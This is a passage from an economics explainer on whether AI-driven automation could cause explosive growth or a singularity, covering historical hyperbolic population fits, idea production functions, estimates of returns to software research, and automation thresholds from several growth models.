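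These sources would raise income more if β were lower. If β were 1, nearly tripling research would nearly triple income in the long run instead of raising it by 43 percent. Growth would still fade once research stopped rising, though more slowly.

If population declines, the share of people in research has to rise faster to maintain the same rate of growth. With population falling by 1 percent a year, the 15-fold increase in the last row would maintain 1 percent growth for 67 years instead of 90. Income would then approach a ceiling of 3.1 times today's level, compared with 1.6 times if the research share never rose.

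## Was the world economy already heading for a singularity?

Until about 1960, world population and output grew along a curve that, if extended, reaches infinity in the first half of the twenty-first century. They left that curve when people began having fewer children as they grew richer, so accelerating population growth can no longer lead to a singularity. The earlier growth is still good evidence that growth can speed up when extra output supports more people who look for ideas.

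### The loop between people and ideas

For most of history, better technology led to more people but hardly raised living standards. The economic historian Brad DeLong dates this pattern from about 5000 BC to 1500 in *WEEK 2* (2026), his course notes on Malthusian economics. A better plough fed more people, some of whom found further improvements, which fed still more people.

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) models this loop. Output depends on technology, population and a fixed amount of land. When income per person rises above a certain level, population grows until crowding brings income back down, as Thomas Malthus argued in 1798. Population is therefore always as large as technology allows, and its growth rate is proportional to that of technology. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to the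 number of people. Together these assumptions make the growth rate of population proportional to population itself.

Population p then follows the same equation as output in the strict form of a technological singularity. With k a constant,

growth of p = kp gives p(t) = p(0) / (1 − kp(0)t).

Every year 1/p falls by k, so it reaches zero, and p becomes infinite, when t = 1/(kp(0)). Mathematicians call this accelerating pattern hyperbolic growth. Under exponential growth, which has a constant rate, p stays finite at every date.

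A singularity follows if the growth rate is proportional to the economy's size raised to any power B above zero, not just B = 1. The time left is 1/(B × the current growth rate).

### Does the record fit?

In the most famous extrapolation, which was probably a joke, Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) predicted in *Doomsday* that world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. They fitted a curve to 24 population estimates from the start of the Christian era to 1958, and B came out at about 1, according to the mathematician Brad Willms in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* Population was still slightly ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway to the date, but then quickly fell behind. With B at 1, the curve doubles whenever the time left halves, so it went from 2.7 billion in 1960 to 5.4 billion in 1993, 10.8 billion in 2010 and 21.6 billion in 2018.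 On the predicted date, the world had about 8.3 billion people.

Kremer tested the same pattern on estimates going back to one million BC. Population grew by less than 0.001 percent a year between 200,000 and 10,000 BC, 0.04 percent between 10,000 BC and AD 1, 0.07 percent between AD 1 and 1600, and about 2 percent in the 1960s. Over the whole record, annual population growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people.

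Kremer uses modern data to rule out the possibility that technology sped up by itself and population followed. In the idea production function, this would mean a λ of zero and a β of about −3, so that each idea makes the next one much easier to find. Technology roughly doubled after the Second World War, which would have raised its growth rate eightfold, but the actual growth rate rose nowhere near that much.

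His other test uses a natural experiment. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced further, and by 1500 they had. The Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, with their cities and calendars, and then mainland Australia. Tasmanians came last and lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower. If land area made no difference, the chance of the four regions falling in this order would be 1 in 24. Adding tiny Flinders Island, whose people died out, makes it 1 in 120.

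Kremer also calculated how densely populated each region should have been in 1500, after choosing k to match the Old World.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² in 1500 | Model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (matched) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

The model's predicted densities are about right for Australia and Tasmania but too low for the Americas by a factor of six. The model also needs a k about six times as large as in Kremer's population regressions. Kremer suggests several reasons, such as too low an estimate of the population in 10,000 BC. I put more weight on the ranking of the regions than on the densities, but the ranking covers only four or five cases, and the regions differed in climate, crops and animals as well as size.

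### Later dates for infinity

Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, extended the analysis to world output and stock market indices, and put the singularity at 2052, give or take ten years. Simpler curves with singularities in 2030, 2040 and 2050 all fitted the population data tolerably well, and a fit with the date left free gave 2078. They narrowed the range by letting the curve oscillate faster and faster as it approaches the singularity, but the extra parameters would tighten the fit whether or not the oscillations are real. They interpreted the date as a sign of a change of regime rather than a forecast of infinite population, and thought the change had probably begun when population growth peaked around 1970.

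The most careful attempt is *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) by David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy. He built a model in which random shocks affect all later growth, as when a plague that kills a third of Europe also removes future inventors. He fitted it to gross world product, the total output of the world economy, since 10,000 BC. Earlier researchers had mostly drawn a smooth curve and treated departures from it as noise.

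He estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so growth accelerates more gently than in von Foerster's curve but still reaches infinity. The median date for this was 2047. Other versions of the output data gave dates from 2041 to 2060, and population data alone gave 2175. If the model is right, the chance that output never explodes is about 1 in 10^69. That figure is almost useless as a guide to the real world, because the chance that the model is wrong is vastly larger.

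In Roodman's own checks, output grew faster than the model predicted during the industrial revolution, and it has fallen further behind the predictions in every decade since 1960. By the formula for the time left, a singularity in 2047 would have required growth of about 6.5 percent in 2019. World output had doubled since 2000, growing by only 3.7 percent a year.

The predicted date also moves later as data are added. With data ending in 2000, Roodman's median prediction was 2031. Adding nineteen more years of data moved it sixteen years later, to 2047. Exponential growth would produce roughly this pattern, because at a constant growth rate the estimated time left until the singularity would not shrink.

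Studies with simpler methods also find a break in the mid-twentieth century. In *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth*, Nielsen (2015) plotted one divided by world output, which should fall in a straight line if growth is hyperbolic. The line was straight from AD 1000 to about 1955, then bent towards an exponential path. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) dates the end of the hyperbolic pattern to 1973.

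### How richer parents broke the loop

Kremer's fuller model explains the break without any outside shock. Population cannot respond instantly to better technology, because children take time to raise. As ideas come faster, population falls behind and income per person starts to rise. At low incomes, people have more surviving children as they get richer. Above some income they have fewer, because their time becomes more valuable and they spend more on educating each child. Accelerating growth therefore eventually makes people rich enough to have fewer children, which ends the acceleration. Demographers call the shift to small families and long lives the demographic transition.

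World population growth peaked at about 2.1 percent a year around 1970 and had halved by 2020. If the relationship in Kremer's regressions had continued to hold, the 2024 population of 8.2 billion would have been growing by 4.3 percent a year.

The same idea production function can therefore lead to either extreme. Suppose β is 3, λ is 1 and land earns a tenth of all income. A 1 percent improvement in technology makes further ideas 3 percent harder to find, but while the loop works it also supports 10 percent more people to look for them, so growth accelerates. In general, with γ as land's share of income,

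growth of population is proportional to p^(λ − βγ).

After the demographic transition, the same improvement still makes ideas 3 percent harder to find, but it no longer adds people. Growth then fades, as it does whenever population levels off.

The exponent is sensitive to land's share. Kremer's upper estimate for γ is about a third, and with β at 3 that makes the exponent exactly zero, so the loop would have produced steady growth. Since growth in fact accelerated, either land mattered less than that, or ideas were not getting harder to find as quickly as modern figures suggest. Kremer's attempt to match both ancient and modern growth gives a β of 0.6 and a λ of 1.2. Roodman likewise sees no clear long-run trend towards ideas becoming harder to find. These inferences depend heavily on the assumed shares, so they are weaker evidence about β than the modern research data, but they suggest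 a lower value.

Even if fertility had stayed high, people alone could not have produced a singularity in the strict sense, because hyperbolic growth would eventually have required them to multiply faster than they can. If every woman had seven children, population would grow by about 4 percent a year, by the rough formula for long-run fertility, and it could hardly grow much faster. With β at 3 and λ at 1, growth in ideas would then settle at 1.3 percent a year. Even with β at zero, output would still be finite at every date.

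### How good are the ancient numbers?

One widely used indicator gives a margin of error of plus or minus 100 percent for world population in 10,000 BC. Published series look similar largely because they share sources. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) notes that Angus Maddison, the leading compiler of historical output figures, relied heavily on a 1978 population atlas for everything before 1500. Kremer used the same atlas. DeLong, whose output series many of these studies use, warns in a paper hosted by Equitable Growth that agreement between estimates does not make them correct.

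Ancient output figures are even shakier, since they are mostly population estimates multiplied by an assumed income. Roodman sets income at $400 a head in 10,000 BC and fills the gaps before 1500 by assuming it rose in step with population. So his output series is not really independent evidence that growth accelerated. But errors in the early levels don't change the result much. When he shifted all the figures up or down by their margins of error, the median date moved only to 2043 or 2050.

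Kremer's result also depends heavily on a few recent observations. Only ten of the 37 growth rates in his main regression come from periods that began with more than a billion people, and all ten are from after 1850. When he gives more weight to longer periods, the slope hardly changes but the fit gets noticeably worse.

Acceleration is much less regular in the earlier record. By Kremer's figures, population grew by 0.14 percent a year between 1000 and 500 BC and did not grow that fast again until after AD 1000, by which time it was five times as large. In *Puzzling properties of the historical growth rate of income per capita explained* (2016), Nielsen needs two hyperbolas to describe population, a fast one until about 500 BC and a slower one from about AD 500.

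Income per person fits worst of all. When Roodman applied his model to it, the typical simulated path reached infinity by 6600 BC. For most of history, population growth accelerated while living standards barely moved. Living standards then rose abruptly, a pattern no smooth hyperbola can reproduce.

### Three eras instead of one curve

Past growth may not have followed a single curve. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) divides the past into eras of roughly constant growth. In its preferred version, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and industry is gradually moving the economy towards a doubling time of 6.3 years. This version has an average error of under 2 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best-fitting hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004.

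The comparison somewhat overstates the case for separate eras, because Hanson's curves have more free parameters. His earliest data are also doubtful. He uses an estimate of half a million people for the period before 500,000 BC, but Roodman found that the density and land area behind it multiply to 9.65 million. Still, historians recognise the changes brought by farming and industry on other grounds, and a slow period followed by a sudden rise fits separate eras better than one smooth acceleration.

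Growth could speed up again even if it came in separate eras. Each of Hanson's eras grew more than a hundred times faster than the one before, and if another followed the same pattern, output would double every one to two weeks. This forecast extrapolates from two or three transitions. By the same reasoning, the next era should have begun in 1976 or 1996, once output had multiplied in the industrial era as much as it grew in earlier eras. Industry was also predicted to double output every 6.3 years, or by nearly 12 percent growth a year, and it has not reached that pace. If new eras did keep coming, each a hundred times shorter than the last, they would all fit into a finite time, so, as Roodman points out, this too would end in a singularity.

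### What the long record can support

None of the dates deserves much weight, because they come from curves that stopped fitting the data in the 1960s. Demographers understand why this happened and do not expect it to reverse soon. Growth in the leading economies also shows no sign of accelerating again.

There is better evidence for the mechanism, that more people produce more ideas. Kremer's comparison of isolated regions and the long rise in population growth both suggest it, though modern national data could not establish it by themselves. The record also shows that growth rates can change enormously. Coefficient Giving argues from this that even someone who trusts none of the models should give some probability to another large increase in growth. That seems right, but the argument doesn't establish how high that probability should be, and the last major change in population growth was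 a decline.

Roodman takes the infinities as a sign that the world economy is less stable than growth theory usually assumes. When he added natural resources that production uses up to his model, the simulated economy collapsed instead of exploding.

The loop broke because extra output no longer led to extra people. Alexander (2019) suggests that AI might restore it by turning money into researchers. Machines would not take twenty years to mature, and rising incomes would not reduce their production as they have reduced human birth rates. But people produced every idea in the historical record, so we cannot use it to judge whether machines can do enough of the work to replace them.

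## What would AI have to automate for growth to speed up?

A lasting speed-up in growth requires extra output to pay for more machines, and those machines to find ideas faster than ideas get harder to find. Depending on the model, machines would have to do between about an eighth and three quarters of all tasks. Most of that range comes from disagreement about how easily chips and software will keep improving. Keeping growth from fading is easier, but it also requires machines that keep improving.

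### The pace needed to avoid a slowdown

A machine that does a researcher's work adds to research just as another person would. The idea production function therefore still applies if effective research input E (human researchers plus whatever machines add to or substitute for their work) replaces the number of people N:

growth of A = α E^λ A^(−β).

Ideas grow steadily at λ/β times the growth rate of research input, so keeping their growth at g requires

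growth of E = βg / λ.

With β at 3, λ at 1 and g at 1 percent, effective research input has to grow by 3 percent a year. If the number of human researchers is constant, AI must raise the average researcher's output by 3 percent a year. If the number of researchers falls by 1 percent a year, AI must raise the average researcher's output by about 4 percent a year. The next table gives the requirement for other values of β, with λ and g unchanged.

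| β | Yearly gain per researcher, constant number | Yearly gain, number falling 1 percent a year | Total gain over 100 years, constant number | Total gain, falling number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 percent | 2 percent | 2.7-fold | 7-fold |
| 1.7 | 1.7 percent | 2.7 percent | 5.5-fold | 15-fold |
| 3 | 3 percent | 4 percent | 20-fold | 55-fold |
| 4.6 | 4.6 percent | 5.6 percent | 99-fold | 270-fold |

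A gain of 3 or 4 percent a year is small by the standards of computing, but it has to continue. An AI tool that doubled every researcher's output and then stopped improving would postpone the slowdown by only 23 years if β is 3.

How many research tasks AI would have to automate depends on the elasticity of substitution between them. Suppose every project needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, and machines do a share f of them instantly and at no cost. People then spend all their time on the remaining tasks, so output per researcher rises by a factor of 1/(1 − f). Automating half the tasks doubles it. For output per researcher to grow 3 percent a year for 50 years, machines would have to take over 78 percent of today's research tasks, or 95 percent for the growth to last a century.

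If the elasticity is 1 instead, more of one task can make up for less of another, and effective research input grows at f times the growth rate of the machines' input. Machines that do a tenth of the tasks then provide all of the 3 percent growth in research input if their own input grows by 30 percent a year. Chip density has grown by about 35 percent a year for half a century, so that rate isn't outlandish, though it would have to last.

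### Growiec's four outcomes

Growiec's 2022 model covers the whole economy and holds population constant, so any lasting growth must come from technology and machines. It divides production into hardware, which performs physical actions, and software, which supplies the instructions. Human muscles and machines are hardware. Human thinking, computer programs and AI are software.

Production needs both hardware and software, and a lot of one can't make up for a lack of the other. Within each category, however, machines can replace people. *Hardware and software*, a later paper by Growiec and two co-authors, measures both for the United States from 1968 to 2019. Machines made up a rising share of hardware, digital programs made up a rising share of software, and total software grew faster than hardware.

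Four outcomes follow, depending on how far machines replace human thinking and whether they contribute to research.

| What machines can do | Outcome |
| --- | --- |
| Some production tasks, no research | Secular stagnation |
| Some production tasks and some research | Steady growth |
| Every task in production, or every task in research | Large growth acceleration |
| Every task, with technology that improves hardware without limit | Technological singularity |

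In the first case, people do all the research, so technical progress fades as it does on any population plateau. Extra machines can't make up for the lost progress because production still needs human thinking. In the second case, some of the extra output becomes laboratory equipment and computers, so research input keeps growing even though the number of researchers doesn't. Better technology and more research equipment can then sustain each other.

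Full automation removes the human limit. A program can run on any number of computers once someone has written it, so the scarce input is programmable hardware, meaning computers, robots and other machines that follow code. If each unit of hardware produces b units of output a year, people reinvest a share s of output, and a fraction δ of the hardware wears out, then

growth of hardware = sb − δ.

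Suppose hardware worth $100 produces $40 of output a year, half of that output goes into new hardware, and 5 percent of the hardware wears out each year. The economy then grows by 0.5 × 40 − 5 = 15 percent a year and doubles about every five years. It can keep growing at that pace without new ideas. If technology also keeps raising b, the growth rate keeps rising, which is the fourth case.

Growiec regards both ends of this scale as implausible. *Hardware and software* clearly favours the third outcome, with full automation of production and an "order-of-magnitude acceleration" of growth. From a base of 2 percent a year, that would be about 20 percent.

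### Are stagnation and singularity really implausible?

The case against stagnation is that it requires research without machines, while actual research is full of them. But machines have to contribute a great deal before they can keep growth from fading. Suppose research equipment increases in line with the economy's other capital, and capital earns a third of income. An improvement of 1 percent in technology then eventually raises the capital stock by 1.5 percent, because some of the extra output becomes capital, which raises output again. If machines do a share f of research tasks and λ is 1, this adds 1.5f percent to research input, while the same improvement makes new ideas β percent harder to find. Growth therefore behaves as if β were

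β − 1.5f.

If β is 3 and half of research tasks are automated, the adjusted value is 2.25, and growth that starts at 1 percent falls to 0.31 percent after a century. It falls to 0.25 percent if no research is automated and to 0.4 percent if all of it is. Growth is steady only if 1.5f equals β, so the second outcome is as much of a knife-edge case as fully endogenous growth. Ordinary laboratory equipment therefore slows stagnation but does not prevent it. Preventing it takes machines that improve much faster than capital in general, as computers have.

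The case against a singularity rests on thermodynamics. Every physical action uses energy, and no design can get more work out of a quantity of energy than it contains. Output per unit of hardware, b, therefore has a ceiling. Once b reaches it, growth stays constant at sb − δ, though that rate may be very high.

This rules out both infinite output and, as a permanent state, Growiec's preferred outcome, because hardware growing by 20 percent a year would also run out of energy. Humanity uses roughly 20 terawatts of power, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If energy use grew by 20 percent a year, it would reach that total in less than 50 years. At 2 percent a year, it would take about 440 years. An economy can also grow by making better things with the same energy, but then the ceiling on physical work limits the value of output less tightly.

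How much the limits matter for the next century depends on how far away they are. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, assumes that after AI takes over AI research, efficiency could still rise by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, or between a millionfold and ten quadrillion-fold. Forethought equates this with 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent pace, at which the effective computing power used in training has risen about tenfold a year. The range is an assumption, but if it is even roughly right, physical limits would stop an explosion only after it had radically changed the economy.

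### When AI improves its own software

The smallest loop that could produce a singularity can run on existing hardware. AI systems improve AI software, which lets the same chips run more AI researchers, and those researchers improve the software further. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Whitfill and Wu, gives an early example of the first step. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that searches for better algorithms, found improvements that cut the training time of language models by 1 percent.

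Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI software, measured so that doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers a given chip can run. If AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed, research input is proportional to A. Putting this into the idea production function gives

growth of A is proportional to A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ − β).

A 1 percent improvement in software (A) speeds up research by λ percent because there are more researchers, and slows it by β percent because the next improvement is harder to find. If λ is larger than β, growth accelerates and A becomes infinite at a finite date. If λ is smaller, progress slows down. Economists usually write the condition for acceleration as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the return to research. For the American economy as a whole, r is only about a third, but that figure is for total factor productivity, and software has its own λ and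 β. The arbitrary choice of units made β hard to interpret for chips and corn, but here A has to be measured in researchers.

If software efficiency is growing at rate g when the loop closes, the time to the singularity is

1 / ((λ − β) g).

Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, models the case with λ at 1 and β at 0. He assumes that AI doubles in capability every 18 months and that people start out 100 times as capable. AI catches up after 10 years and takes over its own development, and its capability reaches infinity 2.2 years later. Misjudging the starting gap by a factor of 100,000 moves that date by less than 25 years. The date is much more sensitive to β, which he sets to zero without evidence. If β were 0.9, the last stage would take 22 years instead of 2.2, and with β at 1 or more there would be no singularity.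 He also shows that if growth depends only on the logarithm of AI's capability, the growth rate rises forever but capability stays finite at every date, which is a singularity only in the wider sense.

Progress would still be rapid if r fell just short of the threshold. Suppose software is tripling in efficiency every year when AI takes over the research, and λ is 1. If r is 1.2, the formula gives a singularity in about five and a half years. If r is 0.83, progress slows from the start, but after five years software is still about 40 times as efficient as it was at the beginning and is improving by almost 70 percent a year. So r determines whether the loop eventually reaches a singularity, but it has much less effect on progress in the first few years.

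### Estimates of the returns to software research

The best data come from computer chess. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, summarises work on Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Stockfish's developers estimate how much each update improves its playing strength, and Epoch AI's researchers converted those gains into the extra computing time needed for the same improvement. They measured research effort by the number of tests run on proposed changes. They estimate r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the threshold of 1 is a little over one standard error away.

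They also looked at computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. The middle estimates of r were all above 1, but none of the results differs from 1 by a statistically significant margin, and in each field they had only one average rate of progress to compare with the number of people publishing. Two of the measures also don't quite fit the theory, because the loop depends on how efficiently AI runs once it has been trained. The computer vision data track how efficiently programs train, and the reinforcement learning data track how few examples they need.

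In a later Epoch AI essay, Ho and Whitfill estimated r for language models, measuring research effort by the number of published papers. Their 90 percent credible interval lies entirely above 1. This is the most favourable evidence for a software explosion, but papers are a poor measure of effort at companies that spend heavily on computing and publish little.

They therefore tried a second approach based on OpenAI's inputs from 2022 to 2025. Its staff grew at a continuous rate of 0.85 a year, which means it more than doubled, and its spending on computing power grew at 1.3, or almost fourfold a year. Ho and Whitfill gave computing a weight of about two thirds, its approximate share of research spending. If software efficiency grew at 1.1, or threefold a year, the return is

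r ≈ 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96.

An estimate of r this close to 1 is inconclusive. OpenAI also uses ideas from academic research, where staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly than at the company. Including academia would lower the measured growth of inputs and raise r. However, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that most software progress may come from better training data, and that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a few changes that help more as training runs get larger. With a fixed number of chips, the gains from those changes would run out.

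Both approaches so far leave out a serious obstacle, which is that AI researchers need computing power for experiments as well as for thinking, and better software doesn't supply more of it. If experiments have a weight of two thirds in research, doubling the number of AI researchers on fixed hardware affects only the remaining third. Ho and Whitfill calculate that this divides every estimate of r by three and puts them all below 1. Their figures for OpenAI then imply an r of about 0.32. At that value, if software efficiency again starts out tripling every year, progress would slow quickly, and the total gain after five years would be about ninefold instead of 40-fold.

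The adjustment assumes that more thinking can partly make up for fewer experiments. Whitfill and Wu tested this and got opposite answers from two versions of their analysis. If small experiments are good enough, researchers and computing power are substitutes. If experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest training runs, the two are strong complements, and software progress can't explode on fixed hardware, whatever the value of r.

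A software-only singularity is possible but looks less likely than not. Epoch AI reaches a similar conclusion, and notes that hardware and software have improved together, perhaps because faster chips let people try more complex algorithms. That counts against explosive growth from software alone, but not against a feedback loop in which the number of chips grows too.

### When output buys more machines

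The wider economy can reinvest its output in more chips, robots and factories. Coefficient Giving argues that enough automation could therefore produce increasing returns to capital and technology alone, without a growing population.

The clearest case is an economy in which machines do everything. Output is A^σ K, where K is the stock of machines. With b as the output of each machine at today's technology,

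growth of K = sbA^σ − δ.

Doubling the machines doubles output, so growth doesn't fade as capital accumulates. Growth also rises whenever technology improves. Suppose K starts out growing at 15 percent a year, as in the earlier example, with σ = 1 and β = 3. If people still do all the research and their number is constant, A rises by only 60 percent in a century, but that raises the growth rate of K to 27 percent a year. The growth rate keeps rising without bound, though output is finite at every date.

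If machines do the research too, research input grows along with K. Ideas still get harder to find, with the same β of 3, but the number of machines looking for them rises exponentially or faster. A therefore grows at an increasing rate, which makes K do the same. If A grows by 1 percent a year at the start and λ is 1, K is growing by more than 30 percent a year after two decades, and output becomes infinite after about three decades. A larger β would delay this explosion but not prevent it, whereas in the software loop a β of 3 would stop progress almost at once. The explosion depends on technology raising the output of each machine without limit, which Growiec rejects.

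Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a chapter published in 2019, worked out what happens when machines do only part of the work. Let a be the share of production tasks that machines do, and f their share of research tasks. In both activities the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1. The feedback has two halves:

- A 1 percent improvement in technology eventually raises the stock of machines by σ/(1 − a) percent, through higher output and reinvestment.
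- A 1 percent increase in machines eventually improves technology by λf/β percent, through more research.

If the product of the two is above 1, each trip round the loop produces a bigger improvement than the one before. Growth therefore explodes when

σλf > (1 − a)β.

The economist Philip Trammell found and corrected an error in the original proof of this condition, but the condition itself did not change. *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Jones, 2026) gives a shorter proof, which ChatGPT 5.2 Pro produced when Jones gave it the problem. The proof measures K and A on scales that remove the diminishing returns within each equation, leaving only the feedback between them. It also shows that wear and tear doesn't alter the threshold, because wear and tear is proportional to the stock of machines, while the feedback grows more than proportionally and eventually outweighs it.

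The chapter's worked example assumes that machines do half of all production and research tasks, with a β of 0.5 in the notation used here. Growth then explodes if σ is above 0.5. That β is much lower than the estimates from modern research data. The next table uses those estimates, with σ and λ set to 1.

| β | Share of all tasks, if production and research are equally automated | Share of production tasks, if research is fully automated |
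| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50 percent | any share above zero |
| 1.7 | 63 percent | 41 percent |
| 3 | 75 percent | 67 percent |
| 4.6 | 82 percent | 78 percent |

In this model the share of tasks that machines do equals capital's share of income, which is now about a third. With a at a third, completely automating research would be enough only if β were below 1.5. Trammell and Korinek reach the same conclusion more generally in their review of the literature. They find that fully automating production, so that machines can build more machines, dramatically raises growth in nearly every model. Automating research speeds up this rise but may not cause it alone. Growiec's result is more optimistic, since fully automating either production or research is enough.

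Even after automation passes the threshold, the singularity can be decades or centuries away. If β is 3, research is fully automated and technology initially grows by 1 percent a year, the wait is at least 50 years with 80 percent of production tasks automated and at least 300 years with 70 percent automated. These are minimum times because they assume that investment keeps up instantly.

### Why do the thresholds differ so much?

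The threshold is far lower in a model by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek. In their model, growth becomes explosive once machines do 13 percent of tasks in every sector, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*.

The difference comes mainly from how they treat technology. Aghion and his co-authors use a single stock of ideas, which improves slowly under modern estimates of β. Davidson and his colleagues separate chips, software and the rest of the economy. For a given increase in research effort, chips and software have improved much faster than the rest, and machine workers are made of them.

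A rough calculation shows how this lowers the threshold. Say that the machine workforce is the capital invested in computers, times the performance of chips, times the efficiency of software. Machines do a share m of the tasks in every kind of research, and the same share of the tasks that people used to do in production. The return to research is about 5 for chips (the inverse of the β of 0.2 implied by Moore's law), about 1 for software and about a third for the economy as a whole. If the machine workforce grows by 1 percent, the eventual effects are:

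| Channel | Increase in the machine workforce |
| --- | --- |
| Better chips | 5m percent |
| Better software | m percent |
| More investment | 1.5m percent |
| Total | 7.5m percent |

The last channel works through output. Labour earns two thirds of income, so the extra machine work adds 0.67m percent to output, and better technology adds another 0.33m percent. Reinvestment then multiplies the sum by 1.5. Growth explodes if 7.5m is more than 1, meaning m is above 13.3 percent.

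The close match with the published figure is partly luck, because the published model gives the channels different weights. In that model, automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on an explosion as automating a task in producing goods, compared with five times as much in the rough version. But chips account for most of the result in both. If the return to chip research fell from 5 to 1, perhaps because transistors can't shrink much further, the threshold would rise to 29 percent.

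World Commerce Review calls the effects of automation on growth "highly convex", and the calculation also explains why. Each improvement leads to further improvements, so an initial gain of 1 percent ends up as 1/(1 − 7.5m) percent, where m is the share of tasks that machines do. The total gain is 1.6 percent if machines do 5 percent of tasks, 4 percent if they do 10 percent, and 10 percent if they do 12 percent. An economy could therefore be fairly close to the threshold while its growth still looked normal.

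The slides for *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) open with a prediction that automating AI research alone would be enough for explosive growth, because automated AI engineers could then solve whatever problems remained in automating everything else. The newer version, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), comes close to the same conclusion. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5 percent of tasks elsewhere leads to a singularity within six years.

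When r for software is near 1, the software loop almost sustains itself and needs only a small contribution from the other sectors. That contribution must be larger if experiments use up scarce computing power. In the rough calculation, giving experiments a weight of two thirds in software research raises the automation needed in other sectors from almost nothing to about 6 percent. If software research depended on computing power alone, the figure would be about 8 percent. So a shortage of computing power would probably stop a software explosion on fixed hardware, but it would only modestly delay one in which AI also helps to design and pay for better chips.

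That makes the 13 percent figure more robust than it looks in one respect, but like the older model's 75 percent, it depends on tasks being fairly easy to substitute for one another, with an elasticity of 1. If the elasticity is below 1, the tasks that machines can't do become bottlenecks, and automating a fixed share of tasks can't sustain explosive growth. Davidson and colleagues find that their result still holds if machines take over the remaining tasks fast enough, in which case the share of tasks automated matters less than how fast it rises.

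### Can all the new researchers work at once?

In every calculation so far, research speeds up without limit as researchers are added. Even with λ below 1, enough researchers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. Engineers have to identify an improvement, install it and test it before starting on the next one, and adding engineers doesn't remove this wait.

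His alternative is a ceiling on how much research people and machines can usefully do at the same time. Better tools raise the ceiling. For example, an accurate simulator lets engineers test many factory designs at once, and software that coordinates teams of AI agents lets one project use more chips. An explosion depends on whether the ceiling rises as fast as the number of AI researchers.

Suppose the ceiling in the software loop is proportional to A^p. Once research reaches the ceiling, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λp − β), so growth explodes only if λp is greater than β. With λ at 1 and β at 0.8, the software loop explodes if there is no ceiling. If p is at least 1, the ceiling rises at least as fast as the number of researchers and has no effect. If p is 0.9, the explosion still happens but takes twice as long as it would without a ceiling. If p is 0.8, automation may raise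 the growth rate, but growth then stays steady.

Nobody has estimated p. Trammell thinks that in the past a lack of researchers usually held research back more than the difficulty of coordinating them. If so, historical data contain little information about the ceiling, and an r above 1 is necessary but may not be sufficient for a software explosion on fixed hardware. He still expects automated research to produce an explosion, because AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people and may also become more capable individually. They should be easier to coordinate because new copies start with everything the earlier ones have learned. Some models count only the number of AI researchers, but Ho and Whitfill argue that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would achieve little. A gain in intelligence could therefore be worth more or less than the same gain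 in numbers.

Competition could also change what the extra researchers work on. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models firms that choose between combining closely related ideas, which is safe but yields small advances, and combining distant ones, which is riskier but yields large advances. AI makes distant combinations easier to find, so at first more automation leads to more radical research. But it also helps competitors replace each new product sooner. Under some conditions, automating more than a certain share of research pushes firms back towards small, quick improvements. Growth may still rise because innovations come more often, but it slows in some of the paper's simulations. This effect would lower the value of each additional researcher, and none of the explosion thresholds accounts for it.

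Experiments could narrow these uncertainties faster than more historical data. Trammell suggests giving ever larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and seeing when extra agents stop helping. Repeating the test with better coordination software would show how fast that limit rises. Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning researchers different computing budgets to measure how much their progress depends on computing power. The hardest possibility to test is that only the largest experiments are informative, because few organisations have enough chips to run them.

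## What could stop AI from causing a growth explosion?

AI could make most work almost free and still leave the economy only modestly richer, if the remaining work is essential and machines can't do it. Economists call such tasks weak links. They prevent a growth explosion if machines never take them over, and otherwise delay it. Slow experiments, power shortages and regulation would also mostly delay an explosion. Resources in fixed supply, and services that people want only from other people, could set lasting limits on growth.

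### The arithmetic of weak links

Most thresholds for explosive growth assume that the elasticity of substitution between tasks (ε) is 1. Weak links arise when it is lower.

The arithmetic is simplest when ε is 0.5, because shares of income then behave like shares of travel time. If someone spends half of a two-hour journey on a train and half on foot, even an instantaneous train only halves the time. In the same way, if tasks that earn a share s of income become unlimited, and the output of all other tasks stays fixed, GDP rises by a factor of

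1 / (1 − s).

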